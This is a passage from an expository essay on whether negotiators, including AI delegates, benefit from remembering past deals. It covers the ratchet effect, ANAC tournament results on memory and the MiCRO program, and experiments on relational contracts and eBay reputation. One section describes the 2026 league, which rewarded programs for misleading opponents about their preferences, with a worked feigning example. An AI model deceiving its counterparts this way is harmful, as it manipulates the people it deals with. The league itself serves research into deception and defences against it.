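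The buyer's valuation also has to be stable. If the unit's value to the buyer is drawn independently in each deal, as either 100 or 60, the first purchase reveals nothing about the buyer's valuation in the second. The buyer then has no reason to hold back, and the seller expects 133 with or without a memory. Most real relationships fall between these extremes. The price a clinic will pay for gloves during a flu wave is a poor guide to what it will pay in summer, although its typical monthly use may change little.

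Pricing based on past purchases, surveyed in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005), can also be profitable for other reasons. Acquisti and Varian find that it is generally profitable when the seller can offer better service to previous customers, when sellers compete, or when the seller cannot commit to a pricing policy. Better service lets buyers benefit from being recognised. If the supplier remembers which glove sizes each clinic uses and packs the boxes accordingly, the clinics have less reason to hide what they want.

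The finding about commitment is consistent with the example, in which the seller loses money because it cannot commit. A seller who cannot commit will use the record once it exists, because by then using it is profitable. The loss comes earlier, when buyers who expect this refuse to pay more than 64.

### Making forgetting believable

To earn the 133, the seller has to convince the buyer that it will forget. If high-value buyers believe its promise to forget, they pay 100 in the first deal. The second deal then brings in 63 in today's money if the seller keeps its promise, but 79.2 if it secretly consults its records and offers 60 to those who refused. A buyer who understands this temptation won't believe a promise alone.

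A written contract may not solve the problem. Suppose the contract fixes the price at 100 for both deals, and the buyer turns down the first unit. The refusal suggests that the unit is worth only 60 to the buyer. If so, both sides would gain from cutting the second price to just under 60. If they are free to renegotiate, they will make that cut, and a high-value buyer who expects it will turn down the first unit too. This is why Hart and Tirole also study long-term contracts that the parties cannot bind themselves to leave unchanged.

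A fresh delegate might make the promise more credible. The seller could let an auditor whom both sides trust confirm that the software starts every session from the same saved state and stores nothing afterwards. Nobody can run such a check on a human salesperson. The auditor would also have to check what the seller feeds into the software, because the seller must keep invoices for its accounts, and one invoice showing a sale at 100 is enough to cause the ratchet effect. A seller that gives each new delegate a file of past prices, or quietly raises the minimum price in the mandate, loses this advantage.

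A seller with many customers could instead build a reputation for never pricing on purchase history. If breaking the promise to one buyer would lead the others to expect the same treatment, the seller could lose far more than the 16.2 it gained. This works only if buyers remember and talk to one another, so it still relies on memory, on the buyers' side.

### Resetting only one side

The most serious objection to a fresh delegate is that the clinics can restart their own delegate but not the supplier's sales team. The pricing example shows how costly a one-sided reset can be.

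Suppose a high-value buyer sends a fresh delegate to a seller that remembers. The delegate's mandate is to get the best result in today's session for a unit worth 100 to the buyer. It will accept a price of 100, or just below, because refusing would gain nothing today. The seller then charges 100 again in the second deal, and the buyer loses the 36 that a far-sighted negotiator would have gained. A delegate with no aims beyond the session, as Drexler recommends for safety, thus behaves like the short-sighted buyer in the economic model.

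The principal can prevent this by setting the first limit at 64 instead of 100. But working out that figure requires knowing that another deal is coming, that the seller keeps records, and roughly what the seller believes. In Drexler's scheme, the manager would work it out with AI advice. Planning ahead becomes part of writing the mandate instead of the delegate's job, and a principal that writes careless mandates will lose money.

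A supplier can also learn the mandate. Suppose earlier delegates, allowed to pay up to $4.90 a box, accepted that price in the final hour. The supplier can then hold out for $4.90 every quarter. At that price, with fast delivery and fast payment, the clinics are no better off than if they bought from the wholesaler. The limit still keeps the price from going higher.

A supplier can predict copies of one program more easily than a succession of human buyers, who differ in temperament and make different mistakes. Varying the delegate's tactics at random, as PonPokoAgent did, makes what the supplier has learned less useful. A negotiator also does not always need to know its opponent. MiCRO, a simple tournament program that keeps no model of the other side, has been competitive with programs that do.

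The counterpart can also make false claims about the past. The supplier's sales manager might tell the delegate that the clinics agreed last quarter to a 5% increase, or that they still owe a favour for the winter delivery. A delegate with no history cannot tell whether either claim is true. If its mandate requires it to ignore all such claims, it will refuse to honour real commitments, and the supplier may stop granting favours. If it accepts them, the supplier has a reason to invent more. The delegate could pause the session and ask the clinics' manager, but that works only if the manager has kept track.

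These disadvantages are smallest when the counterpart has little to learn or little power to use what it learns. If ten wholesalers sell identical gloves at published prices, a supplier that knows the clinics' habits still cannot charge much more than the other nine. The disadvantages are largest when a buyer deals for years with the only good source of a specialised product and has poor alternatives to a deal.

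The two sides could agree to reset both negotiators, which would remove the difference in what the negotiators know. But neither could then punish dishonesty in an earlier deal, so both would lose the main reason to state their priorities honestly.

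## Tournaments between programs that could store what they learned

If remembering a counterpart helps, negotiating programs with memory should score higher than programs without it. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has let entrants store information between sessions in several of its leagues, so its results provide a test of this.

In 2013, as Renting explains, the organisers first let programs save information between sessions but kept the opponents anonymous. A program could therefore learn how opponents in general tended to bargain but couldn't keep a record of any one of them. The organisers withdrew the option in 2014, when they switched to negotiations with around 10³⁰ possible contracts.

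### Five meetings with the same opponents

The 2017 league let programs recognise opponents they had met before. Three programs negotiated at a time, and all three had to agree to a contract. Each group met five times over the same issues, with the same preferences and three minutes per session. Between sessions, a program could look up its past agreements and how good the earlier offers had been for it. It could not keep the full list of offers, but it could save a model of each opponent to update later.

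Eighteen teams entered, and eight programs reached the final for individual utility. PonPokoAgent won with an average utility of 0.75 without using any information from earlier sessions. It chose at random from five bidding patterns, which Aydoğan and colleagues list. Each pattern sets an upper and a lower limit on the value of the program's offers as time passes. In one, the limits stay close together, and halfway through a session the program proposes contracts worth between 0.89 and 0.95 to itself. In another, the lower limit drops almost to zero and recovers about a dozen times per session.

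The programs in second and third place used their history to demand more. CaduceusDC16, in second place, mostly followed a vote among successful programs from earlier years, but it also rejected every offer below a threshold. If the threshold was 0.6 and the last session ended in a deal worth 0.8, the threshold rose to 0.8. Rubick, in third place, set its minimum against familiar opponents at the highest value that any program had ever offered it. Its designer expected the other programs to be short-sighted.

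Both rules work like the ratchet in the pricing example, so an opponent that looked ahead would avoid making a generous offer. Two programs with rules like these can also demand more in total than any contract can provide, in which case all three parties get only their reservation values.

PonPokoAgent's win shows that a program without memory can beat rivals that have it, but not that lacking memory helped. PonPokoAgent may have been the better bargainer, and with only five sessions, its rivals had at most four to learn from. The league also gave prizes for the product of the three parties' utilities. In that category ParsAgent3, which did use its history, came third with 0.505, just behind the winner's 0.509.

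The 2018 league kept the format and drew 21 entries. AgentHerb recorded every offer it made to each opponent and whether the opponent accepted. It used these records to estimate the probability that an opponent would accept a given contract, using logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes). It then chose offers that all the others were likely to accept, while giving some weight to its own utility. AgentHerb won the prize for social welfare, with an average joint value of 1.89 out of a possible 3.

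Beta One used its history of past sessions to match its opponents' stubbornness or generosity and to adjust settings such as its degree of selfishness. It came third for individual utility. The winner in that category, AgreeableAgent2018, estimated its opponents' preferences afresh during each session.

Sontag, third for social welfare, kept no history and did not model its opponents at all. It based its offers and its acceptances on a fixed curve:

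f(t) = t/2.5 − log₁₀(t/2 + 0.1)

Here t is the share of the session that has passed. The curve starts at 1, falls to 0.78 after a fifth of the session and 0.66 at the halfway point, and levels off at about 0.62. Sontag therefore made most of its concessions early and then waited for the others to make theirs.

After the competition, Aydoğan and colleagues ran another tournament in which the three winners of each category negotiated among themselves. Sontag averaged 0.90, against 0.69 for Agent33 and 0.63 for AgentHerb. AgentHerb had the best records of what the others would accept and used them to make offers that suited the others. Such memory can raise joint value while leaving the negotiator's own principal with the smallest share.

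In the other group, Meng Wan scored 0.81, Beta One 0.79 and AgreeableAgent2018 0.77. These three had won prizes for selfish results, yet their joint value was 2.36, compared with 2.22 for the social-welfare winners.

### Fifty meetings with named opponents

A 2021 league that confined learning to separate phases attracted only eight entries, two of which learned. In 2022 the organisers dropped most of the restrictions on memory. Each program received the name of its current opponent and a directory where it could save any data. Negotiations went back to two parties. Each pair met 50 times, for up to 60 seconds each time, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

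The organisers generated a new scenario for every session, with between four and ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible contracts. Because preferences changed every time, the only useful thing a program could store about an opponent was how it bargained. The clinics, by contrast, buy the same gloves every quarter and could reuse an estimate of the supplier's priorities, so the 2022 results may understate the value of memory to them.

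Random scenarios can favour one side, so the organisers ran each tournament a second time with the preferences swapped, after erasing everything the programs had stored. They repeated the whole procedure five times, for a total of 85,500 sessions.

Nineteen valid programs took part, and 11 of them used stored data to change their behaviour from session to session. *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamTeam109Agent won with an average individual utility of 0.725. ChargingBoul, the program that checks how late its opponent conceded in their previous session, came second with 0.724. LuckyAgent2022 came last with 0.301, because a bug in its learning mechanism kept it from reaching agreement in two thirds of its sessions.

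LuckyAgent2022's designers fixed the bug, and Renting reran the tournament with 25 repetitions instead of five. LuckyAgent2022 rose to second place with a score of 0.724. The memory bug had lowered its score by 0.42, more than twice the gap between first and last place in the rerun.

The top four programs in the rerun all used memory. ChargingBoul led with 0.739, and DreamTeam109Agent and SuperAgent followed LuckyAgent2022 with 0.721 each. The best program without memory, RGAgent, came fifth with 0.707. Renting concludes that the learning programs clearly outperformed the others. Averaging the published scores for each group gives the size of the difference:

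| | 11 programs with memory | 8 programs without |
|---|---|---|
| Individual utility | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Joint value | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Sessions that ended in a deal | 79% | 85% |

The programs with memory got more for themselves but reached fewer deals and created less value. The two programs with the highest agreement rates, AgentFish and Agent007, had no memory and agreed in 99% or more of their sessions. They did so at the expense of their own scores. AgentFish, for example, averaged 0.59 while its opponents averaged 0.91. The strategies that Renting describes use memory to decide how much to demand and when to give way, and none of them grants a favour in one session to get one back in the next.

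These averages compare programs from different teams, and a team that built a memory may also have written better or tougher tactics in general. Separating the effect of memory from that of tactics requires testing the same programs with their memory removed.

### Wiping the storage

Renting did this by emptying every program's directory after each session, so that every meeting was like the first. The table shows each learning program's rank among all 19 programs by individual utility.

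| Program | Rank with memory | Rank without |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 2 | 4 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 2 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 7 | 18 |
| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 11 | 9 |
| PinarAgent | 12 | 13 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 17 | 19 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

Five of the 11 programs ranked higher with memory, four ranked higher without it, and two ranked the same. This result supports memory much less strongly than the comparison between groups does. Some of the changes are also indirect, because every program lost its memory at once and a program can rise when its rivals fall.

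DreamTeam109Agent dropped 14 places without storage, but that probably overstates what memory is worth. The program starts by accepting only the small percentage of contracts that are best for itself, and raises that percentage for an opponent if its results against them are poor. It also records how fast each opponent replies, so that it can guess which offer will be the last and accept it. Without storage, it treats every opponent as new and never gets past its demanding opening position. Tjaronchery10Agent, which refuses to concede in its first sessions with any opponent, has the same problem and came last.

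A designer who knew a program would have no memory wouldn't give it an opening position that only makes sense as the first step of a long adjustment. Renting acknowledges that programs built to learn may have come to depend on their learning mechanisms, and suggests that future leagues also score entrants on single meetings.

ChargingBoul is closer to a fair comparison, because it has a complete plan for a first meeting. It stores only two numbers about each opponent, both from the latest session. The first measures how late the opponent made most of its new offers. The second measures how late those offers improved in value, which helps the program tell an opponent that concedes from one that never does. If the first number is 5, ChargingBoul waits until the last 3% of the session, just under two seconds, and then makes large concessions to save the deal. It came first both with and without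 this information, so its ordinary tactics were enough to win, though memory may still have raised its score.

SmartAgent did far worse with memory than without. Renting doesn't explain why, but with memory SmartAgent reached a deal in only 57% of its sessions, the lowest rate of all. AgentFO2 also ranked lower with memory. It classifies opponents by how much their offers change from one to the next, then sets its minimum demand from what it has seen of them. If an opponent is also adjusting, that classification can be out of date by the next session.

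Removing storage also changed the rankings of programs that had no memory. MiCRO, a simple program described below, fell from 10th place to 14th when its opponents lost their storage. Renting notes that opponents with memory can become better at reaching agreements with programs that have none. Some of the benefit of one side's memory therefore goes to the other side.

The experiment did not test what happens when a principal's own delegate forgets and the counterpart remembers, which is the case that matters most to a principal choosing for itself. Testing it would require wiping one program's storage and leaving everyone else's alone. The nearest evidence is RGAgent, which came fifth although more than half of its opponents could keep records on it. At least in this tournament, programs with memory did not exploit it badly.

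### More meetings and different opponents

Fifty meetings may be too few for the scores of learning programs to stabilize. Renting therefore ran a tournament of 1,000 rounds, with 342,000 sessions, and tracked each program's average score over the latest 100 rounds. Scores shifted noticeably until about round 400, and the small changes after that still altered the ranking. Programs without memory had steadier scores throughout. AgentFO2 stood out because its results got worse as it gathered more experience.

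Two programs that exchange thousands of offers a minute can finish 400 rounds quickly, but the clinics and their supplier, who meet four times a year, would need a century. Even the official league's 50 meetings correspond to more than 12 years of quarterly contracts. A human buyer and supplier will usually be in the early, unsettled part of such a curve, so a negotiator with memory needs to learn from very few meetings to be useful to them.

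The results also depend on which other programs take part. Renting filtered the results of the full tournament to rank the programs in all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19. This is reasonable because none of the programs appeared to react to anything except its current opponent and their shared history. Every program came first in some groups. ChargingBoul won about two thirds of the groups that included it and never finished below sixth. MiCRO won fewer than 1% of its groups.

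Which strategy wins depends on the other programs in the tournament. A stubborn program wins when the others concede easily, but if the others refuse to concede, a program that does concede will win because it gets at least some deals while they get none with each other. Results also depend on how much conflict there is between the two sides. DreamTeam109Agent came first in the scenarios with the most conflict and seventh in those with the least.

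Shymanski, who designed ChargingBoul, reports that it finished only tenth, with a score of 0.62, when the developers of a program called ANOTO tested it against a different set of opponents.

### How MiCRO works

Dave de Jonge, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, introduced MiCRO in 2022. It stores nothing between sessions and makes no attempt to estimate what the other side wants. It follows four rules:

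1. Sort all possible contracts from best to worst for yourself, and offer the best one first.
2. If the opponent makes an offer that it has not made before, offer the next contract on your list.
3. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, repeat one of your own, picked at random.
4. Accept the opponent's offer if it is at least as good for you as the offer you would make next.

Suppose the clinics and the glove supplier both use MiCRO. To keep the list short, fix the price at $4.50 and allow only the extreme terms for delivery and payment. The weights from the first glove example give these utilities:

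| Contract | Delivery | Payment | Clinics | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | after 60 days | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 days | after 10 days | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 14 days | after 60 days | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | 14 days | after 10 days | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The clinics' program opens with A. The supplier's program is about to offer D, which is worth 0.75 to the supplier, so it rejects A and offers D. Because D is a new offer, the clinics' program moves down its list to B. It rejects D, which is worth only 0.25 to the clinics, and offers B. B is also the next contract on the supplier's list, so the supplier's program accepts.

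The two programs found the trade of fast delivery for fast payment in three offers, although neither knew the other's priorities. Their method, MiCRO, works because each side concedes only as often as the other does and makes the smallest concession available each time. Two copies of MiCRO always reach a Pareto optimal contract.

MiCRO does badly when the other side won't change its offer. If the supplier's program kept repeating D, the clinics' program would keep offering A and B until time ran out, and in the tournament both would score zero.

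The method also needs many offers. MiCRO's sessions in Renting's rerun averaged about 4,600 offers. If a human sales manager made only ten offers, MiCRO would move at most ten steps down a list of perhaps several thousand contracts, which might be almost no concession. The buyer could shorten the list, as in the example, but would have to decide in advance which contracts to leave out.

### Choosing which program to send

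MiCRO came tenth in Renting's rerun, with an average of 0.640. A tournament average gives all 19 opponents equal weight, but in practice few principals would choose a program that had done poorly. Renting therefore analysed a different game, in which two principals each pick one of the 19 programs to negotiate for them. To do this, Renting repeated the tournament and had every program also negotiate with a copy of itself.

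A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither principal could do better by switching programs while the other's choice stays the same. For three of the programs, the table gives the average utility of the program in the row when it meets the program in the column.

| | Against ChargingBoul | Against SuperAgent | Against MiCRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 |
| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
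| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 |

If the supplier sends MiCRO, the clinics do best by sending MiCRO too, which gets them 0.820. The next best of the 18 other programs, ChargingBoul, would get them 0.764. The same is true for the supplier, so MiCRO against MiCRO is an equilibrium. If both sides sent ChargingBoul, either could raise its result from 0.809 to 0.822 by switching to MiCRO, so that pairing is not an equilibrium.

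SuperAgent against itself is the only other equilibrium in which each principal settles on a single program. Each side gets 0.767, and a principal who switched to MiCRO would get 0.657. SuperAgent is a learner, so the best reply to it is a program with memory.

Both principals would prefer the MiCRO equilibrium, which gives each 0.053 more, but to reach it each has to expect the other to choose MiCRO. If the clinics know only that the supplier will send either MiCRO or SuperAgent, MiCRO is the better choice when they think the chance of meeting it is above about a third.

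Renting also found 21 equilibria in which principals choose at random among several programs. All of them yield less. In the best one, each principal picks SuperAgent 66% of the time and MiCRO 34%, and expects 0.712.

### Why MiCRO can be both tenth and an equilibrium

Nearly all of the difference between ChargingBoul, which finished first, and MiCRO, which finished tenth, comes from their negotiations with the nine programs that finished below MiCRO. Against those nine, ChargingBoul averaged 0.72 and MiCRO 0.52. Against the eight other programs that finished above MiCRO, ChargingBoul averaged 0.76 and MiCRO 0.75.

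Several of those weaker programs were stubborn. MiCRO averaged only 0.10 against ProcrastinAgent and 0.21 against SmartAgent, while ChargingBoul averaged 0.49 and 0.43 against the same two. These results count as much as any others in the tournament, but they hardly matter in the game of choosing a program, because ProcrastinAgent would get 0.085 against MiCRO and no sensible principal would send it.

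Renting infers that learning is most useful when a program can exploit weaker opponents, and that learning programs may lose their advantage when only strong opponents are left. ChargingBoul's results fit the first claim only loosely. It beat MiCRO by a wide margin against weak opponents, but it also came first without its memory, so much of that margin probably comes from its late concessions to stubborn opponents.

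A principal's choice of program depends on the market. A purchasing department that deals with hundreds of sellers, some of which use badly designed software, faces something like the full tournament. A company that bargains every month with one sophisticated counterpart is in a situation closer to the game of choosing a program, where a program with no memory can be hard to improve on.

The equilibrium analysis also has weak points, and Renting discusses several. It assumes that both principals know the whole table of results and reason perfectly from it, and it covers only the 19 programs in the league. A new program with memory could score above 0.820 against MiCRO, and the equilibrium would then disappear.

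The scenarios may also have suited MiCRO. In about a third of them, two copies of MiCRO would reach the contract with the highest joint value, and in about half they would come within 0.025 of it. Renting leaves open why random scenarios have this property and whether real negotiations share it. But all the programs did better in these scenarios, and the tournament ranking changed little when Renting analysed them separately.

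### The 2023 and 2026 leagues

The organisers repeated the learning challenge in 2023, and fifteen teams entered. Under the rules, each program again had a storage directory and 50 sessions with every opponent, and scenarios never repeated (ANAC, 2023). Renting's ExploitAgent won on individual utility, and de Jonge's MiCRO2023 came second (ANAC, 2023).

The published results don't include scores or describe what ExploitAgent stored, so its win can't be credited to memory. MiCRO2023 finished second, while MiCRO had finished tenth a year earlier, but the 2022 competition had already shown how much a ranking can change when the opponents change.

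The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) no longer allow programs to save any information between negotiations, either in memory or on disk, even though they will meet the same opponents several times.

The challenge in *ANAC 2026* was to mislead the opponent. The organisers had announced this plan in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), as a way to study deception in automated negotiation and defences against it. The rules give the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If they bargain honestly, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they might split the apples equally. But if Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can "give up" the bananas and ask for all the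 apples and cherries in return.

The clinics could try the same thing on a supplier that counts how often each term appears in their offers. They care little about late payment (a weight of only 0.1). If they insisted on 60 days in every offer, the supplier's model would give payment the highest weight, and the clinics could then agree to pay sooner in exchange for a lower price.

The league scored each program on its deal and on how well it estimated its opponent's preferences compared with how well the opponent estimated its own. For program A, the score was

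(u(ω) − r)/(u_max − r) + τ_A/(τ_A + τ_B)

The first term is A's gain over its reservation value r, as a share of the largest gain possible. In the second term, τ_A measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how accurately A's model ranks the possible contracts from B's point of view. τ_B measures the accuracy of B's model of A in the same way. The two programs divide one extra point, and A can get more of it by modeling B accurately or by misleading B.

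Suppose the clinics' program reaches a contract worth 0.65, with a reservation value of 0.45 and a best possible contract worth 1. The first term is 0.20/0.55, or 0.36. If its model of the supplier has an accuracy of 0.8 and the supplier's model of the clinics has an accuracy of 0.4, the second term is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The program therefore scores more for the relative accuracy of its model than for the contract. A program with no model of its opponent, such as MiCRO in its original form, scores zero on the second term.

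A ban on memory makes deception safer. The supplier's program has no record that the clinics gave up late payment easily last time, so the clinics can use the same trick in every session. A league with the same scoring but with storage allowed would test whether programs learn to discount a known deceiver's signals, but the organisers have not run one.

The 2026 league ended in August. The leaderboard on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) page gives each entrant a single total, which does not separate points for good contracts from points for successful deception. As of October 2026, the organisers had not published the rules for 2027 or said whether programs will be able to store anything between sessions.

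## People who bargain with the same partner again

The programs in the tournaments kept only their saved data from one session to the next. People also remember favours and slights, and others hear about how they behaved. Whether this history helps them depends on what each side remembers and whether anyone acts on it.

### Buyers and sellers who can find each other again

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) studied whether people in a laboratory market would form lasting relationships when nobody enforced their promises. In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) ran the same market with sellers in short supply. Together, the experiments involved 493 students in Zurich, in groups of 17. The researchers were interested in firms and workers, but described the task to the students as trade between buyers and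 sellers.

Each group traded for 15 periods. In every period, a buyer could offer a price and ask for a quality from 1 to 10. A seller who accepted received the price and then decided what quality to deliver. Higher quality cost the seller more, and the buyer earned ten times the quality minus the price. For example, a buyer who paid 40 earned 30 points if the seller delivered a quality of 7, but lost 30 if the seller delivered a quality of 1. The seller kept the 40 either way.

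In some groups the participants had permanent ID numbers, so a buyer could send a private offer to a seller who had delivered well in an earlier trade. In other groups the computer reshuffled the numbers every period. Those participants remembered their past trades, but they couldn't tell whether they had met a partner before.

When sellers were in short supply, average quality was 6.7 if partners could recognise each other and 4.9 if they could not. At the same price, that difference is worth 18 points per trade to the buyer. Each average comes from only five groups, but the difference is statistically significant. The two conditions differed only in whether people could find the same partner again, so the result is also evidence that being able to do so raised quality.

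A quality of 4.9 is still well above the minimum of 1. Some sellers repaid a generous price with good work even when dealing with a stranger, so recognition added to decency that was already there.

Brown and colleagues report that buyers in the 2004 experiment enforced quality mainly by ending the relationship after poor work, and that this threat had a powerful effect on sellers. Most trades began with a private offer to a particular seller, and the two sides shared the gains equally.

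The researchers also ran groups in which sellers had to deliver exactly the quality the buyer had asked for. These participants had permanent numbers too, but made little use of them. With sellers in short supply, more than 85% of trades were between partners who did not trade again in the next period. People formed relationships when they needed them to get good quality, and otherwise took the best offer available.

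For the clinics, this suggests that a shared past is most valuable on matters the contract can't settle. Anyone can check whether the gloves arrived within two days, but it is harder to prove that the supplier has started sending gloves that tear more easily. The experiment is also better evidence about keeping promises than about haggling, since its participants posted and accepted offers and did not trade one issue against another.

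All participants knew there would be exactly 15 periods. If everyone were selfish and expected the same of others, the backward reasoning described earlier would lead sellers to deliver the minimum from the start. Instead, when partners could recognise each other, quality rose slightly until about period 11 and then fell sharply. This fits the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players imitate cooperative ones until few deals remain. When sellers were scarce and nobody could recognise a partner, quality stayed roughly level throughout.

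Buyers offered better prices to sellers who had delivered high quality in the previous period. They might have done so out of gratitude or to encourage good work in future. Brown and colleagues separated these motives by looking at the last period, when buyers had no future work to encourage. Past quality raised offers less in that period than in the four before it, so gratitude was not the whole explanation.

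### When the seller has other offers

A negotiator who makes a sacrifice for the sake of a relationship benefits only if the other side stays. *Negotiating over Time* (Mannix et al., 1995) studied the mobility of negotiators and the framing of the short-term sacrifice as possible obstacles to good agreements over time.

The Zurich market shows what happens when sellers can easily switch buyers. In the first experiment, 10 sellers competed for 7 buyers, and any seller without a trade earned only 5 points for that period. In the second, 10 buyers competed for 7 sellers. The table covers the groups in which people could recognise each other and sellers chose the quality. The last row is calculated from the average quality and price.

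| | Sellers plentiful | Sellers scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in relationships of two or more periods | 62% | 47% |
| Trades in relationships of six or more periods | 45% | 23% |
| Average quality | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average price | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Buyer's average profit per trade | 28.9 | 12.8 |

Relationships were less common when sellers were scarce, although their frequency varied so much between groups that the difference in the first row could be due to chance. In both markets, buyers offered a new contract to 80% of the sellers who had delivered the quality they asked for, but sellers were more likely to turn the offer down and go to someone else when they were scarce.

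Quality hardly changed in the seller's market, however. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the higher prices, which led sellers to give more in return even outside a lasting relationship. The total gains from trade therefore stayed about the same, while the buyers' profits fell by more than half.

Buyers also paid for loyalty when sellers were plentiful. Their private offers to the seller they had last traded with averaged 23.5 points higher than the offers they posted for anyone to accept. When sellers were scarce, the difference was 14.6 points. The premium gave sellers a reason to keep the buyer's business, though a manager who compared only prices might mistake it for overpayment.

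It also explains why prices responded weakly to competition. When the rules guaranteed quality, prices were 39.7 points higher when sellers were scarce than when they were plentiful. When sellers chose the quality and partners could recognise each other, the difference was only 14.1 points. Buyers with many sellers to choose from could have pushed the price lower, but they would have had little reason to expect good work at that price. A delegate told to get the lowest price this quarter would probably stop paying that kind of premium without knowing what it was for.

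### Employers who did not punish poor work

A similar experiment in Ghana had very different results. Davies and Fafchamps (2015), in *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished*, recruited 304 students from universities in Accra to play employers and workers on tablets. The employer offered a payment and asked for a level of effort, and a worker who accepted then chose how much effort to make.

| Effort | Benefit to employer | Cost to worker | Joint gain |
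|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| High | 40 | 6 | 34 |

Suppose an employer pays 20. If the worker makes a high effort, the employer earns 20 and the worker 14. If the worker makes a low effort, the worker earns 20 and the employer loses 15. Cheating therefore gains the worker 6 points in this contract. But if it loses the worker another contract on the same terms, the worker gives up at least 14 points in the next. The threat of not being rehired should be enough to deter cheating, provided that the employer carries it out and no other employer offers the same terms.

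The employers didn't carry it out, and kept offering high payments to some workers who made very little effort. The workers got most of the gains, and employers often lost money. The software showed employers a chart of how well each of their past workers had complied, so forgetting doesn't explain their behavior.

In another version of the game, which 108 of the students played, every employer could also see how workers had behaved towards the other employers. The researchers told the workers this in advance. This shared record did not improve effort either.

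Davies and Fafchamps contrast their result with the one from Zurich and link theirs to evidence of management problems in African labour markets. But the two experiments also differed in design. Relationships in Accra could last only five periods instead of 15, which left less time to benefit from a good reputation. Employers in Accra also had to say how they would respond to each level of effort before they knew which one the worker had chosen, and people may react less sharply to imagined cheating than to real cheating.

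The versions with several partners had three employers for three workers, so a worker who lost one job had a good chance of finding another. That can't be the whole explanation, because buyers in Zurich punished poor quality even when sellers were scarce. The result still shows that a record of past conduct has no effect on its own. If the clinics keep a complete record of late deliveries but reorder on the same terms every quarter, the record gives the supplier no added reason to deliver on time.

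### What an established name is worth

The experiments in Zurich and Accra mostly concern pairs who meet again, but a reputation can also affect people meeting for the first time. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a reputation is worth on the online auction site, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale.

Fifteen earlier studies had compared sellers with different ratings. Most found that buyers paid more to sellers with better ratings, though several found no effect. But experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and have better goods. Any of these could raise the price, and a researcher who sees only the auction page may attribute the higher price to the rating instead.

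Resnick and colleagues avoided this by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score of more than 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. A random device assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the pairing. He gave the same service under every name.

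The researchers discarded two pairs because of a listing error. In the remaining 198, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. The established name did better in 81 pairs, worse in 58 and the same in 59. After allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or a little over a dollar on a typical lot.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a discount of about 1% to a premium of about 19%. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that a good reputation cannot lower the price. It also comes from one dealer in one small market, and from auctions, where the seller doesn't bargain over terms.

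The experiment also does not separate the effect of public reputation from that of personal relationships. Some of Swanson's earlier customers may have returned because they already knew him. Past buyers who had left him a rating made up 24% of the bidders on his usual account, counting each bidder once per lot, compared with 11% on the new accounts. Resnick and colleagues so could not rule out that some or all of the premium came from customers' own experience with him.

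Either way, the premium depended on the seller's name. Swanson had the same skill and memory when he sold under a new account, but buyers couldn't tell who he was. A fresh delegate that negotiates in the clinics' name could keep the benefit of their good reputation even though it remembers nothing, while a persistent negotiator under an unfamiliar name would have to build a reputation from scratch.

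Building a reputation under a new name may take a long time. After 12 weeks, the new accounts had each collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings, and the researchers found no sign that these had narrowed the gap. Buyers have some reason to distrust newcomers, because a seller with bad ratings can open a new account. If newcomers received full prices, sellers would lose little by cheating.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought postcards from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two negative ratings. They then listed 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and prices did not clearly differ. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

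Buyers had good reason to pay attention to a seller's past complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. Buyers had to click through to see the details because the auction page showed only positive ratings minus negative ones, which is a poor record of past conduct if rare failures matter most.

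### Reputation compared with meeting again

Resnick and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels that compared a public reputation with a continuing relationship. A buyer first decided whether to send money to a seller, and the seller then decided whether to ship the item. Buyers were more trusting and sellers more trustworthy when participants could see how others had behaved, but both trust and trustworthiness were higher still when the same two people played repeatedly.

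A good public record therefore replaced part of what a relationship provides. This may be because a buyer who returns to the same seller can respond personally to good or bad treatment, while a stranger has to rely on others to do so. The difference may matter a good deal to a clinic with only one supplier that can deliver in two days. It matters less to a clinic that buys from whichever wholesaler has the best ratings that week.

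### A reputation for hard bargaining

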